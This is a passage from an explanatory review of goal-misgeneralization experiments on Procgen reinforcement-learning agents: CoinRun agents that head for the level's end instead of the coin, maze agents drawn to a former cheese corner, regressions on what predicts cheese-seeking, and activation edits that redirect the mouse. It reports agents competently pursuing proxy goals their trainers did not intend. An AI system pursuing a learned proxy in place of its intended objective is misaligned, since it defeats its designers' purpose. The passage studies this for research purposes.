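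Langosco and colleagues also made *attribution maps*, which show how much the critic's estimate would change in response to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps sometimes highlighted the coin, enemies and saws too, and it was often hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate. The maps alone therefore don't rule out some effect of the coin. The comparison of the 950 images is clearer evidence because it measures the coin's effect on the estimate directly.

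Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and critic tend to learn different things from the same experience. Their tasks suggest a reason. In training, the future reward that the critic estimates rose as the agent approached the end, because the reward was less discounted and fewer hazards remained. A good estimate therefore depends on how close the end is, and the wall is a large and reliable sign of that. The actor only has to choose an action, and moving or jumping right is a good choice in most of the level, so a good choice depends much less on the distance to the end.

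The critic's value estimates don't directly affect where a test run ends. They influenced the actor during training, but a policy that moves right and one that heads for the wall behave almost the same way on ordinary levels. The permeable-wall test doesn't settle whether a direction can count as a goal, because that depends on how "goal" is defined.

### Whether the network represents the coin

If the coin has so little effect on the actor and the critic, the network may barely represent it. To look for it, Trinh and colleagues first trained an anomaly detector on the activations of their agent's second-to-last layer in ordinary levels. They expected the detector to react to a coin in the middle of a level, but found no correlation between its requests for help and the appearance of such a coin.

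They then trained two helper networks on levels with a moved coin. At each step, a helper chose between the original agent's action and the expert's. One helper received the raw picture and learned to use the expert's action when a coin was in view. It did so 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. The other received only the original agent's activations. It used the expert's action 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges. Many of the moved coins were on ledges, so using the expert there was a good strategy even for a helper that couldn't detect coins.

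The second helper would have earned more reward by using the coin's position if that information had been easy to find. It relied on ledges instead, which suggests that the second-to-last layer contains little usable information about the coin. Earlier layers might contain more, and a method designed to find the coin might do better than a helper trained to collect reward.

Trinh and colleagues conclude more broadly from this that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because the coin was always beside the end wall in training. The network could already use the wall to locate the end of the level, so representing the coin separately would have helped little.

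### Starts to the right of the coin

Every agent in these tests started at the left of the level, so a policy that moves right approached every coin from the left and had a chance of touching it. The published scores depend heavily on this starting position and would probably fall if agents started elsewhere.

If the starting position and the coin's position were both random, the agent would start to the right of the coin about half the time. A policy that only moves right would never touch the coin in those runs, so it couldn't score much above 50%. If it still touched the coin in about 59% of the runs that started to the left of the coin, its overall score would be around 30%. An agent that sought the coin would do well from either side, so this test would separate the two much more clearly than existing tests.

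The existing runs give a little evidence about such starts, because an agent without memory that has jumped over a coin behaves like one that started on the far side. Armstrong and colleagues' agent at the wall is one example. But these states are a biased sample, because they come only from runs that missed the coin, and the agent is usually moving right by then. CoinRun's view also follows the player and shows only part of the level, so a coin far behind the agent may be out of view. The published tests don't place the agent at rest a short distance to the right of a visible coin and record what it does next.

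Because the agent started at the left in every training level, it is also unclear whether it learned to go right or to move away from the starting point. An agent without memory can't know where it started, but it could use features of the picture that show which way leads onward through the level. Mirrored levels, with the start at the right and the end wall at the left, would help to separate the two possibilities if the agent could still play competently in them.

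Trinh and colleagues' 2024 experiment appears to be the latest published CoinRun test with a moved coin. More recent work has studied misgeneralization in other games or across many environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 new environments, and tries to predict their behaviour from how they were trained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the proxy goal and the true one, to check that low reward came from competent pursuit of the proxy. A similar check in CoinRun would report how many runs with a moved coin reach the end wall, and how many touch the coin, die or get stuck.

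## Maps of the policy at every maze square: how many end states there are

When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the maze agent they had trained with the cheese in a fixed corner still went to that corner. They don't say how many runs ended exactly on the corner square, or what the agent did once it got there.

Mini and colleagues found much the same in the two agents with the smallest training regions (the corner square and the top-right 2x2 block). Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5x5 block, so the researchers left both out when they compared the networks.

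A policy that ignores the cheese can still reach it by accident. Suppose a greedy policy took the shortest route to the corner from every square. With the cheese elsewhere, the maze would have two end states, the corner and the cheese. The cheese's basin would be its own square plus every square whose route to the corner passes through it. If the cheese were at the tip of a dead end, its basin would be a single square. But in a full-size maze, the route from the start to the corner covers at least 49 of the 337 open squares, so cheese placed at random would lie on it at least 14% of the time. In the smallest mazes, it would lie on the route about 70% of the time.

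Nobody seems to have checked how closely the fixed-corner agent matches this ideal. Most of the published maps are of the 5x5 agent, which often does go to the cheese.

### How to draw and read a vector field

A vector field shows Mini and colleagues' square-by-square readings of the policy as an arrow on every open square. For each reading, one run of the network gives the probabilities of five actions: right, left, up, down and doing nothing. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of right minus that of left, and its vertical part is the probability of up minus that of down.

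For example, if the network assigns probability 0.55 to right, 0.05 to left, 0.25 to up, 0.05 to down and 0.10 to doing nothing, the arrow extends 0.50 to the right and 0.20 up. Its length is about 0.54, where 1 would mean certainty about one direction.

An arrow has only two numbers, so it can't show all five probabilities. A zero-length arrow could mean that the mouse is certain to stay put, or that it is equally likely to go left or right and will leave the square at the first opportunity. An arrow can also point away from the greedy move. With right at 0.36, left at 0.34 and up at 0.30, it points almost straight up, but the greedy policy goes right.

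Walls cause more trouble, because the arrow includes moves that a wall blocks. In a dead end whose only opening is above, the greedy version of the mouse with the 0.55 probability of going right pushes against the right-hand wall forever. The sampled version goes up with probability 0.25, so it leaves after four steps on average. In a corridor that is open to the right, the same arrow would describe a mouse making steady progress. So a short arrow doesn't always mark an end state, and a long one can if it points at a wall.

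"Greedy" is also ambiguous for this network, because several of its 15 outputs have the same effect. Two of the mouse's four moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs do nothing. A vector field adds up the outputs that have the same effect. Suppose one move has a total probability of 0.45 spread evenly over three outputs, and another has 0.40 on a single output. Choosing the most probable move gives the first, but choosing the most probable output gives the second. Two researchers could therefore both run "the greedy policy" on the same maze and get different end states.

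With these cautions, one can use a vector field to find the basin borders, resting squares and swaps described earlier.

A trained mouse would rarely visit some of the squares on a map. By late training, the 5x5 agent went fairly directly from the bottom left to cheese near the top right, so it would rarely have entered dead ends elsewhere. The arrows in those dead ends still describe the policy and count towards the basins, but training did less to shape them. A trap deep in a dead end might not affect any run from the usual start.

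### What the 5x5 agent's fields look like

Mini and colleagues describe a typical field in a figure caption. When the mouse is near the cheese, it goes to the cheese. From elsewhere, it follows a path towards the top right but stops short of the corner. This maze therefore has at least two end states under the greedy policy.

The cheese's basin can be small. In the maze with seed 59,195, the mouse heads for the top-right corner once it is three tiles north of the cheese, so a border between the two basins must cross the route between that tile and the cheese. The agent navigates competently on both sides of the border. Whether an observer would call it a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker depends on which side it starts from.

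Each basin is a connected piece of the maze, so the border between basins isn't a circle around the cheese. A long dead-end branch behind the cheese could belong entirely to the cheese's basin, while a square just across a wall from the cheese might belong to the other basin. Measuring how distance affects the agent's choice requires statistics over many mazes, because one field can't separate the effect of distance from the effects of the walls.

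Mini and colleagues also drew a different kind of map, showing how strongly the policy favours the route from the start to each square. They multiply the probabilities of all the moves on the direct route and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of moves. Using this geometric mean keeps distant squares from scoring low just for being distant. The scores are highest near the path from the bottom-left corner to the top-right.

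A score of 0.9 for a square 48 moves away means that the mouse has a 0.9^48 chance, or about 0.6%, of walking there without a wrong move. The scores don't measure the chance that it gets there eventually, after a few wrong moves and corrections, which could be far higher. The map also covers only one starting square, so it doesn't show basins.

### End states that are neither the cheese nor the corner

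In seed 0, the mouse settles far below the top-right 5x5 block. At that maze's decision square, it goes towards the top-right corner with fairly high probability, according to *procgen-tools*, the shard theory team's public code. So a run from the usual start will often head for the corner instead of the cheese and end at neither.

The team found the same thing in several mazes besides seed 0, and Mini and colleagues show a field in which the mouse settles towards the bottom right. An edit inside the network can send it the rest of the way to the top. In descriptions of two more fields, for seeds 89,327 and 89,109, the end state is at the top centre of the maze. This is weaker evidence, because the descriptions of some other fields in the same set contradict one another.

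The researchers had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and at first they dismissed mazes like seed 0 as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of the two, though they still thought it had some kind of top-right goal.

That correction concerns the range of places where runs end across different mazes, and doesn't show that any one maze has three or more end states. Seed 0 could have two, the cheese and a spot on the right-hand side, and the top-centre mazes could also have two each. To show that three coexist, someone would have to find starting squares in a single maze that lead the mouse to three different places. A natural first test would be to place the mouse near the top-right corner of seed 0. If it stayed there, the corner would be a third end state that runs from the usual start never reach.

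Comparing the agent with a much cruder rule helps because the rule is easy to analyse. Suppose a mouse in a maze without cheese looks only at the walls around it, moves up or right whenever either way is open, and otherwise pushes against the wall. Each of the 168 passages in a full-size maze leads up or right out of exactly one room. The top-right room has no such exit, so the other 168 rooms have one each on average. For every room with both exits, there is therefore another of these rooms with neither, where the mouse gets stuck.

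In a 3x3 maze shaped like a U, the bottom-left room has both exits and the top-left room has neither. A full-size maze has 168 of 312 possible passages open, so dozens of rooms probably have both exits, and the rule would have dozens of end states.

The 5x5 agent must do more than move up or right, because it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. But if it sometimes fails to take a detour down or left that the walls require, we would expect an end state at the top centre or partway up the right-hand side.

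The cheese may also have been helping. During training there was always cheese somewhere in the top-right block, and the agent could have used it to find the last part of the route, which it can't do when the cheese is elsewhere. One could test these two explanations by putting the cheese in the top-right block of seed 0 without changing the walls. If the agent then gets there, it can handle the walls, and it failed before because the cheese wasn't there.

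Runs also end in unexpected parts of the maze for no obvious reason, though this seems very rare. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (in 89% of 102 cases) but occasionally got stuck in a corner. The explanation for the cheese agents doesn't apply here, which suggests that an agent can get stuck in a place without a history of reward there. A mouse that ends in a corner may therefore have learned to go there, or it may be stuck.

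### The agent that chased its own inventory

Langosco and colleagues found a stranger end state in Keys and Chests, a game they adapted from Procgen's Heist. The agent moves through a maze picking up keys, each of which opens one chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent typically collected all the keys, half of which were useless, before it opened the last chest.

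In the top-right corner of the picture, the game draws icons of the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally, the agent tried to collect these icons while chests remained unopened. The icons can't be collected, so it kept trying until the episode ended.

This end state persists because a key disappears from the inventory only when the agent opens a chest, and the agent has stopped going to chests, so the icons stay where they are. It probably seldom arose in training because keys were scarce and there was always a chest to open. Langosco and colleagues say only that it happens "occasionally".

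This case also shows that agents can end up in the same place for different reasons. The cheese agents go to the top right apparently because the cheese used to be there, while this agent went there because the game displays icons in that corner that look like keys. Final positions alone wouldn't distinguish the two causes, but moving or hiding the icons would.

Mapping this game takes more work than mapping Maze because it would require a separate vector field for each combination of remaining objects and carried keys. An apparent end state on one field may just be the square where the mouse picks up a key, after which a different field applies.

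*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, describes a later experiment with Heist. The maze was cross-shaped, with a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, one in each arm. There were no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It took the blue key first 93% of the time, even though the objects changed arms between trials. In training, the agent had always needed the keys in the order blue, green, red to reach the gem.

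Four targets were in view and equally accessible, but the agent went to the same one in nearly every run from the central start. The blue key isn't an end state, because the run continues after the agent takes it. Still, the result shows that an agent can respond to more targets than runs from one start square reveal. Starting the agent halfway down the green arm would show whether the green key has its own basin.

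### Why nobody knows the usual number

The evidence suggests that, for the 5x5 agent under the greedy policy, many mazes have at least two end states, the cheese and somewhere towards the right or the top. Published pictures can't show how many mazes have only one, how many have three or more, or how large the basins usually are.

The main problem is how the team selected the mazes. They chose mazes that were interesting and small enough to read, and wanted examples of competent pursuit of both the cheese and the corner. They warn that this gives a somewhat slanted view, since the network goes to the cheese in many test mazes. Small mazes are also unusual because the 5x5 block takes up a much larger share of them than of a 25x25 maze, which has far more room for end states outside the block.

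The large sample of runs doesn't fill the gap, because it was meant to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese. The 28.6% of runs that missed the cheese could have ended in the corner, in a place like the one in seed 0, or with the mouse still travelling when time ran out.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of end states per maze for these networks. Dash comes closest, with the complete graphs of small gridworld agents described earlier, and believes nobody had used the method before as an exact test of such trained agents. Nasir and Zenati looked for unwanted attractors in gridworlds and in MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They found none in MountainCar. Neither work covers the Procgen agents.

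Dash lists image inputs and randomly sampled actions among the things that would require approximate methods. For the maze agent they don't. The network takes in a picture, but a given maze produces at most 337 different pictures, one for each position of the mouse, and the network has no memory. An exact census is therefore possible, and the public code already does most of the work. It loads the trained 5x5 network, builds the maze for any seed and computes the action probabilities at every open square. The remaining steps would be:

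1. Draw seeds at random and keep all of them, including the mazes without a decision square.
2. At each square, work out where every action would take the mouse, treating a move into a wall as staying put.
3. For the greedy policy, follow the moves from every square until they repeat, and list the end states and their basins.
4. For the sampled policy, put the probabilities of moving between squares in a table and apply it 500 times, once for each step of an episode. This gives the exact chance that a run from any square will be at any other square when time runs out.

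The last calculation has to stop at 500 steps, because with unlimited time every run would end at the cheese.

Mapping the policy in ten thousand full-size mazes would take at most 3.4 million evaluations of the network, less than 2% of the number of steps in one training run. The shard theory team warns that its code is a work in progress without tests or proper documentation, so it would be wise to compare some of the predictions with ordinary runs.

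A census should report more than the number of end states, because tiny traps can inflate that number. Dash uses a fragmentation index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared basin shares. A full-size maze with one basin of 317 squares and 20 basins of one square each would have 21 end states but a fragmentation of only about 0.11. The ten-square example maze from earlier, at the stage when its basins had four, four and two squares, has only three end states but a fragmentation of 0.64, because where the agent ends up depends much more on its starting square.

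The same code can move the cheese without changing the walls. In a full-size maze, about 113,000 evaluations would give the basins for every combination of cheese and starting position. They would show directly how the border between basins moves as the cheese gets further from the corner, which the published work has had to estimate by comparing different mazes.

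## Statistics from thousands of mazes: what predicts cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues used their large random sample of runs to study how often the 5x5 agent goes to the cheese and what affects its choice, because a few hand-picked maps can't show either.

### How often the mouse reaches the cheese

Of 10,000 mazes, 5,239 had a decision square and no cheese in the top-right 5x5 block. The mouse reached the cheese in about 3,740 of these (71.4%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points), so this agent clearly doesn't ignore the cheese.

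The two filters also make the agent's success rate lower than it would be in random mazes. They mostly remove mazes where the cheese is on the way to the corner or in the block where it always was during training, and the agent should nearly always get the cheese in those. If it got the cheese in every discarded maze, its success rate over all 10,000 mazes would be about 85%.

The rate can also be much lower when the cheese is in an unfavourable place. A 2023 student project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15x15 squares. The mouse found it in 40% of them. Some of these successes may have been accidental, because the route to the top-right corner can pass through the bottom-right one. In 25x25 mazes with the cheese in the same corner, the success rate was extremely low.

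### One distance at a time

Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to look for features of a maze that predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the intercept), and converts the total into a probability, here that of reaching the cheese. They fitted the weights to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible.

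Their version also penalised large weights, which can push the weight of an unhelpful feature to exactly zero. They fitted each regression on 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%.

They tried ten distances, each as the only feature in a regression:

| Distance between | Straight line | Path through the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5x5 block | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
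| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5x5 block | 70.8% | 70.8% |

An eleventh feature, the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the grid, predicted the outcome with 71.3% accuracy. Always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so only the six distances in the top three rows are useful on their own. All six involve the cheese, and the mouse was less likely to reach it when any of these distances was greater.

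The distances in the bottom two rows may still affect where the mouse goes, despite their low scores. Accuracy only changes when the predicted chance of reaching the cheese falls below 50%, which switches the prediction from "cheese" to "no cheese". If a feature lowered that chance from 85% to 60%, a large effect, the regression would still predict "cheese" in every maze and score 71.4%.

### Three distances together

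A regression on all six useful distances had an accuracy of 84.1%. Mini and colleagues repeated it on 2,000 random splits of the data and found that only three of the weights never changed sign. They then ran a regression on those three distances alone, which was right 82.4% of the time:

| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
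| Path from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The intercept was 1.355. Always predicting "cheese" is wrong 28.6% of the time, and using the three distances lowers this to 17.6%. Even a perfect description of the policy would leave some errors, because the mouse samples its actions.

The paper doesn't state the units of the features, but they can't be squares. The cheese in these mazes is always at least 5 squares from the corner, so the first weight alone would push the predicted chance of cheese below 1% in every maze. The weights make sense if the features are standardised, meaning each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If the features are also roughly bell-shaped, the predicted chance averages about 71% over all the mazes, which matches the observed share.

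On that reading, a maze with average values for all three features has a total of 1.355, which gives a 79% chance of cheese. If the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner than average, the total falls to 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and the chance to 49%. If it is one standard deviation closer, the chance is 94%. If only the path from the decision square to the cheese is one standard deviation longer than average, the chance is 69%.

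These figures are rough. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the weights and put more trust in their signs. The shard theory team also plotted the success rate for each position of the cheese relative to the corner and found a clear but nonlinear relationship.

The distance between cheese and corner is by far the best predictor of the three. The researchers attribute this to the cheese attracting the mouse more strongly in situations that resemble training. In training, the cheese was never more than 5.7 squares from the corner in a straight line, and the decision square was almost always inside the 5x5 block too.

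Maze size might account for part of the effect. Cheese can be very far from the corner only in a large maze, and size wasn't one of the 11 features. The student project's comparison of 15x15 and 25x25 mazes has the same problem, since the cheese is also further from the corner in the larger maze. Moving the cheese within mazes of a single size would separate the effect of distance from that of size.

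### Which distance from the decision square matters

The path distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so a regression can estimate their combined effect well but their separate effects less precisely. The variance of each estimated weight is about 1/(1 − 0.886²) = 4.65 times as large as it would be if the two distances were uncorrelated.

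A smaller regression on the same network, using about 550 mazes, gave the path a weight of −0.348 and the straight line −0.745. The larger sample gave −0.577 and −0.516, but both pairs add up to −1.093.

The distance between cheese and corner alone predicts the outcome with 77.3% accuracy. Adding either measure of the distance from the decision square to the cheese raises this to nearly 82%, but adding the other gains only another 0.5 to 0.7 points, or about 26 to 37 mazes out of 5,239. So how far the cheese is from the decision square clearly matters, but these data give little evidence about which measure of distance is responsible.

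The 2,000 random splits can't settle this either, because they all reuse the same mazes and any two of the fitted regressions share about 80% of their data. A new sample is a better test. Mini and colleagues say their conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes, but an earlier write-up by the shard theory team reports an exception. In the second set, leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square did not reduce accuracy.

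This matters because the straight-line effect was one of the project's most prominent claims. The main text of the paper concludes that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, even after controlling for path length. The appendix reports strong confidence in the effect of path length, but only a suspicion that straight-line distance also has an effect. Months before the paper came out, one of the researchers wrote that he would no longer make the straight-line effect a headline result.

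Mini and colleagues report that testing for the effect was the one behavioural experiment proposed before the project began, so they didn't find it by trawling through the data. That counts in its favour, but I'd still treat it as unproven.

In the regression on six distances, the paper misprints the weight on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese as +0.523. The earlier write-up gives −0.523, which fits the statement in the text that this weight never changed sign, since it is negative in the other regressions on this network.

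### Lengthening the path by hand

The regressions predict whether a sampled run reaches the cheese. A longer path could lower the success rate even if the cheese influenced the mouse's moves just as strongly, because the mouse would have more chances to make a wrong move.

How much this matters depends on how confident the policy is. Suppose the mouse has taken one step from the decision square into the branch with the cheese, and then moves forward with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1 at each step. If the cheese is two steps from the decision square, the mouse has a 90% chance of reaching it before returning to the decision square. If the cheese is ten steps away, the chance is still 89%. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the chance falls from 60% at two steps to 34% at ten. Real mazes also have side branches where the mouse can lose time or get stuck, which would make it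 less likely to reach the cheese on long routes.

The shard theory team avoided this problem by editing maze walls by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping all the straight-line distances the same. They then looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese at the decision square, which doesn't depend on anything later in the run. Lengthening the path reliably lowered this probability. Mini and colleagues show one such pair of mazes as vector fields, and the mouse is far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

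This is better evidence of a causal effect than the regressions, because the researchers changed the path themselves. But a longer corridor between the same two squares also has to bend more, so the mouse might be responding to a corridor that leads away from the cheese rather than to the number of steps. The team also describes its experience with such edits as extensive but not rigorous.

Edits that change the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese were harder to make and gave mixed results. One difficulty is that changing this distance means moving the cheese or the decision square. Moving the cheese usually also changes its distance from the corner, which has a stronger effect.

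### Could the mouse be choosing between two fixed targets?

One simple explanation for the effect of path length is that the mouse values both the cheese and the corner, and discounts each according to how many steps away it is. Let P be the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and K the number to the corner. With the discount factor used in training, the mouse would choose the cheese whenever

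**value of cheese × 0.999^P > value of corner × 0.999^K**

On this account, only the difference between P and K matters, and straight-line distances play no role. Because the discount used in training is so mild, a mouse that valued the cheese 2% more than the corner would walk up to 19 extra steps for it. If it valued the cheese 40% more, it would choose the cheese in every maze, since no route is longer than 336 steps. The account can therefore explain why the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and not others only if the two values are nearly equal or the discount is steeper than the one used in training.

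Mini and colleagues mention this kind of agent as a naive first guess. The shard theory team later argued that the regressions rule it out, because some effects of straight-line distance remain after controlling for path length. They prefer to describe the policy as *shards*, separate influences on behaviour that are stronger in some situations than in others.

However, some of the evidence they set aside supports discounting. The first version of the regression, in Mini and colleagues' original post, used four features and was 83.3% accurate. The fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right block. Its weight was positive (+1.326), so the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the block was further away. The researchers had expected the opposite and suspected a statistical artefact. A reader replied that a mouse less willing to make longer trips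 would behave this way, because a longer walk to the top right makes the cheese more attractive by comparison.

The later regressions strengthen the reader's case, although Mini and colleagues don't interpret them this way. In a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always goes through the decision square, so its length is exactly P + K. On its own, a longer route predicts that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese. In the regression on six distances, the weight on this length becomes positive (+1.142), and the researchers treat such changes of sign as a reason not to interpret a feature.

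But that regression also includes P. With P held fixed, P + K can only grow if K grows, so the positive weight means that a longer walk to the corner makes the mouse more likely to choose the cheese. Discounting predicts this change of sign. According to the shard theory team, adding this feature to the three stable ones also raised the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, a bigger gain than from adding either distance from the decision square when the other is already included.

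So the length of the walk to the corner probably affects the choice, but discounting between two fixed targets still can't explain the strongest result. For a given P, cheese that is further from the corner in a straight line usually comes with a larger K. That should make a discounting mouse choose the cheese more often, but the real mouse chooses it much less often.

Two hand-picked mazes in Mini and colleagues' post illustrate what the regression finds across thousands of mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the top right to get the cheese. In the other, where the cheese is further from the corner, it won't make a two-square detour. A mouse that discounts future reward and accepts the first detour should also accept the second, unless the walk to the corner is much shorter in the second maze.

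The shard theory team leaves open a more elaborate model with a single, consistent set of preferences. It makes four assumptions:

- The mouse receives some value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right.
- Being on the same square as the cheese adds a constant amount of value.
- The mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.
- The mouse discounts future value.

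Such a mouse would readily fetch cheese near the top-right corner, because it would lose little of the value it gets from being close to that corner. It would lose more by fetching distant cheese, and more still if the path were longer. The team doubts that this model would match the data in detail, but says it deserves a fair test. The choices at decision squares would not be enough for that test, because a mouse with consistent preferences and one whose priorities change as it moves could make the same choices there.

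### Agents with other training regions

Mini and colleagues ran the regression on three distances for each of 13 networks, whose training regions ranged from 3x3 to 15x15 squares. Each regression used about 550 mazes, so the weights are less precise than those for the main sample.

Two of the three predictors had negative weights in all 13 networks: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner (−1.212 to −2.286) and the path length from the decision square to the cheese (−0.276 to −1.606). The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a negative weight in nine networks, a weight of exactly zero in three and a positive weight in one (the network with the 14x14 region). We would expect roughly this pattern if the third predictor had a weak effect of its own or none, since it would still pick up some of the effect of path length.

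A larger training region doesn't clearly reduce the effect of the distance between cheese and corner. The weight is −1.935 for the 3x3 region and −1.726 for the 15x15 region, with no clear trend in between. This is surprising, because an agent that had often found cheese 10 or 15 squares from the corner should be less affected by that distance.

However, the regression weights don't show how often each agent reached the cheese. An agent that missed it in only a few mazes could still have a large weight if the cheese was most distant in those mazes. The method, as described, also uses the same 5x5 filter for every network. For the 15x15 agent, this filter keeps many mazes where the cheese is in a position it could have had during training, so the regression partly compares familiar positions with unfamiliar ones.

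### One run from one square

The regressions predict in which levels the usual start square lies in the cheese's basin, but they don't measure how far that basin extends within a level.

These statistics also don't show how firmly the start square belongs to a basin. In mazes where the predicted chance of cheese is 49%, the mouse might almost always go to the cheese in half of them and almost never in the other half, or its destination might vary from run to run in all of them. Both would produce the same regression. Running the agent 20 times in each of a few hundred such mazes would distinguish them. In the first case, the mouse would reach the cheese close to 0 or 20 times in most mazes, and in the second, around 10 times.

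The weights might be used, tentatively, to predict where the border between two basins lies. Different start squares in one maze can have different decision squares, all on the route between the cheese and the corner. Since the cheese and the corner don't move, the weights imply that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square is closer to it. The border would be where the predicted chance of choosing the cheese crosses 50%.

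But the weights come from comparing different mazes, where the walls, the maze size and the position of the cheese all change along with the decision square. In the maze with seed 59,195, for example, the border was much closer to the cheese than an average over many mazes would suggest.

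## Edits inside the network: moving the end state and redirecting runs

The regressions compare mazes that differ in many ways at once. Editing a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between receiving the image and choosing an action, is a more controlled experiment because the maze stays the same and only the policy changes. In the 5x5 agent, some of these edits change which end state a run reaches.

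### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has three IMPALA blocks in a row. Each consists of a convolution, a pooling step that shrinks the picture, and two residual blocks, which add what they compute to their input. Mini and colleagues worked on the activations just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

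Each grid keeps the layout of the picture. The game grid is 25 squares wide, so one activation covers an area about one and a half squares wide and high. Convolutions combine only nearby values, so at this stage each activation still depends only on the part of the picture around it. Cheese in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 values, and cheese in the middle can affect about 100.

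One of the researchers noticed that channel 55 had positive values around the cheese, usually about 0.6, and about −0.2 elsewhere. The positive patch moved with the cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. The team then found ten more channels like it by eye. The eleven *cheese-tracking channels* are 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

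### Swapping activations between mazes

*Resampling* replaces the values in these channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, resampling from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes in 200 mazes and checked the most probable action at the decision square. It changed in 40% of cases when the values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference is far too large to be chance. But since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels must also carry a little other information that affects the choice.

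We shouldn't expect the 40% to be close to 100%, because the new cheese position may be on the same branch as the old one or in a place the mouse usually ignores. When Mini and colleagues copied values from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse mostly went to the top right instead.

A second test gave weaker support. In 30 mazes, they measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over all open squares:

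| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position mattered for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the other group. However, the cheese-tracking channels also had the larger effect when the cheese was in the same place, where they should have had almost none. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they picked strongly influence the actions in general.

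This average is also a poor guide to where runs end. In a full-size maze, completely reversing the mouse's choice at the decision square would change the average by at most 0.3 percentage points (1/337), yet could send nearly every run from the start to a different end state. Small changes on hundreds of squares could produce a larger average without redirecting any runs. A reader of the team's first post suggested comparing where runs end up before and after the edit.

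### Drawing the mouse to a chosen square

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and ran the rest of the network as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the position of the edited activation. They had tuned the +5.5 by hand on the maze with seed 0, and it is about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese.

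The edit works best for targets towards the top right. In seed 0 it is reliable in the top half of the maze and less reliable in the bottom half, and in some mazes it doesn't change the most probable route. One of the researchers guessed, without measuring it, that changing about 11 activations in the largest mazes would draw the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time.

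To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used the *normalized path probability*, the geometric mean behind their map of routes from the start. For a target *t* moves away, with move probabilities p₁ to pₜ, it is

**P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)**

If a route has four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.324 and the score is its fourth root, about 0.75.

They removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the scores. In 13x13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

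Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. That is plausible, but the edits are also crude, because they change only one value per channel, while real cheese changes a whole patch. Copying all eleven channels from a picture with cheese on the target square would be a fairer comparison.

The score falls as the target gets further from the route between the start and the top-right corner. With an edit to seven of the channels, the score was roughly 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The mouse was unlikely to visit those distant squares even before the edit, which raised the score at every distance.

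The average score also falls as mazes get larger, but Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes. Both could be true, because a large maze has many more squares far from the main route, and these lower the average.

The score can be high even when the mouse usually makes the wrong choice at a fork, which is a weakness for studying end states. Suppose a route has 48 moves, and the mouse makes each with probability 0.95 except the one at the fork, which it makes with probability 0.01. The score is still 0.86, although the mouse takes the wrong branch 99 times out of 100.

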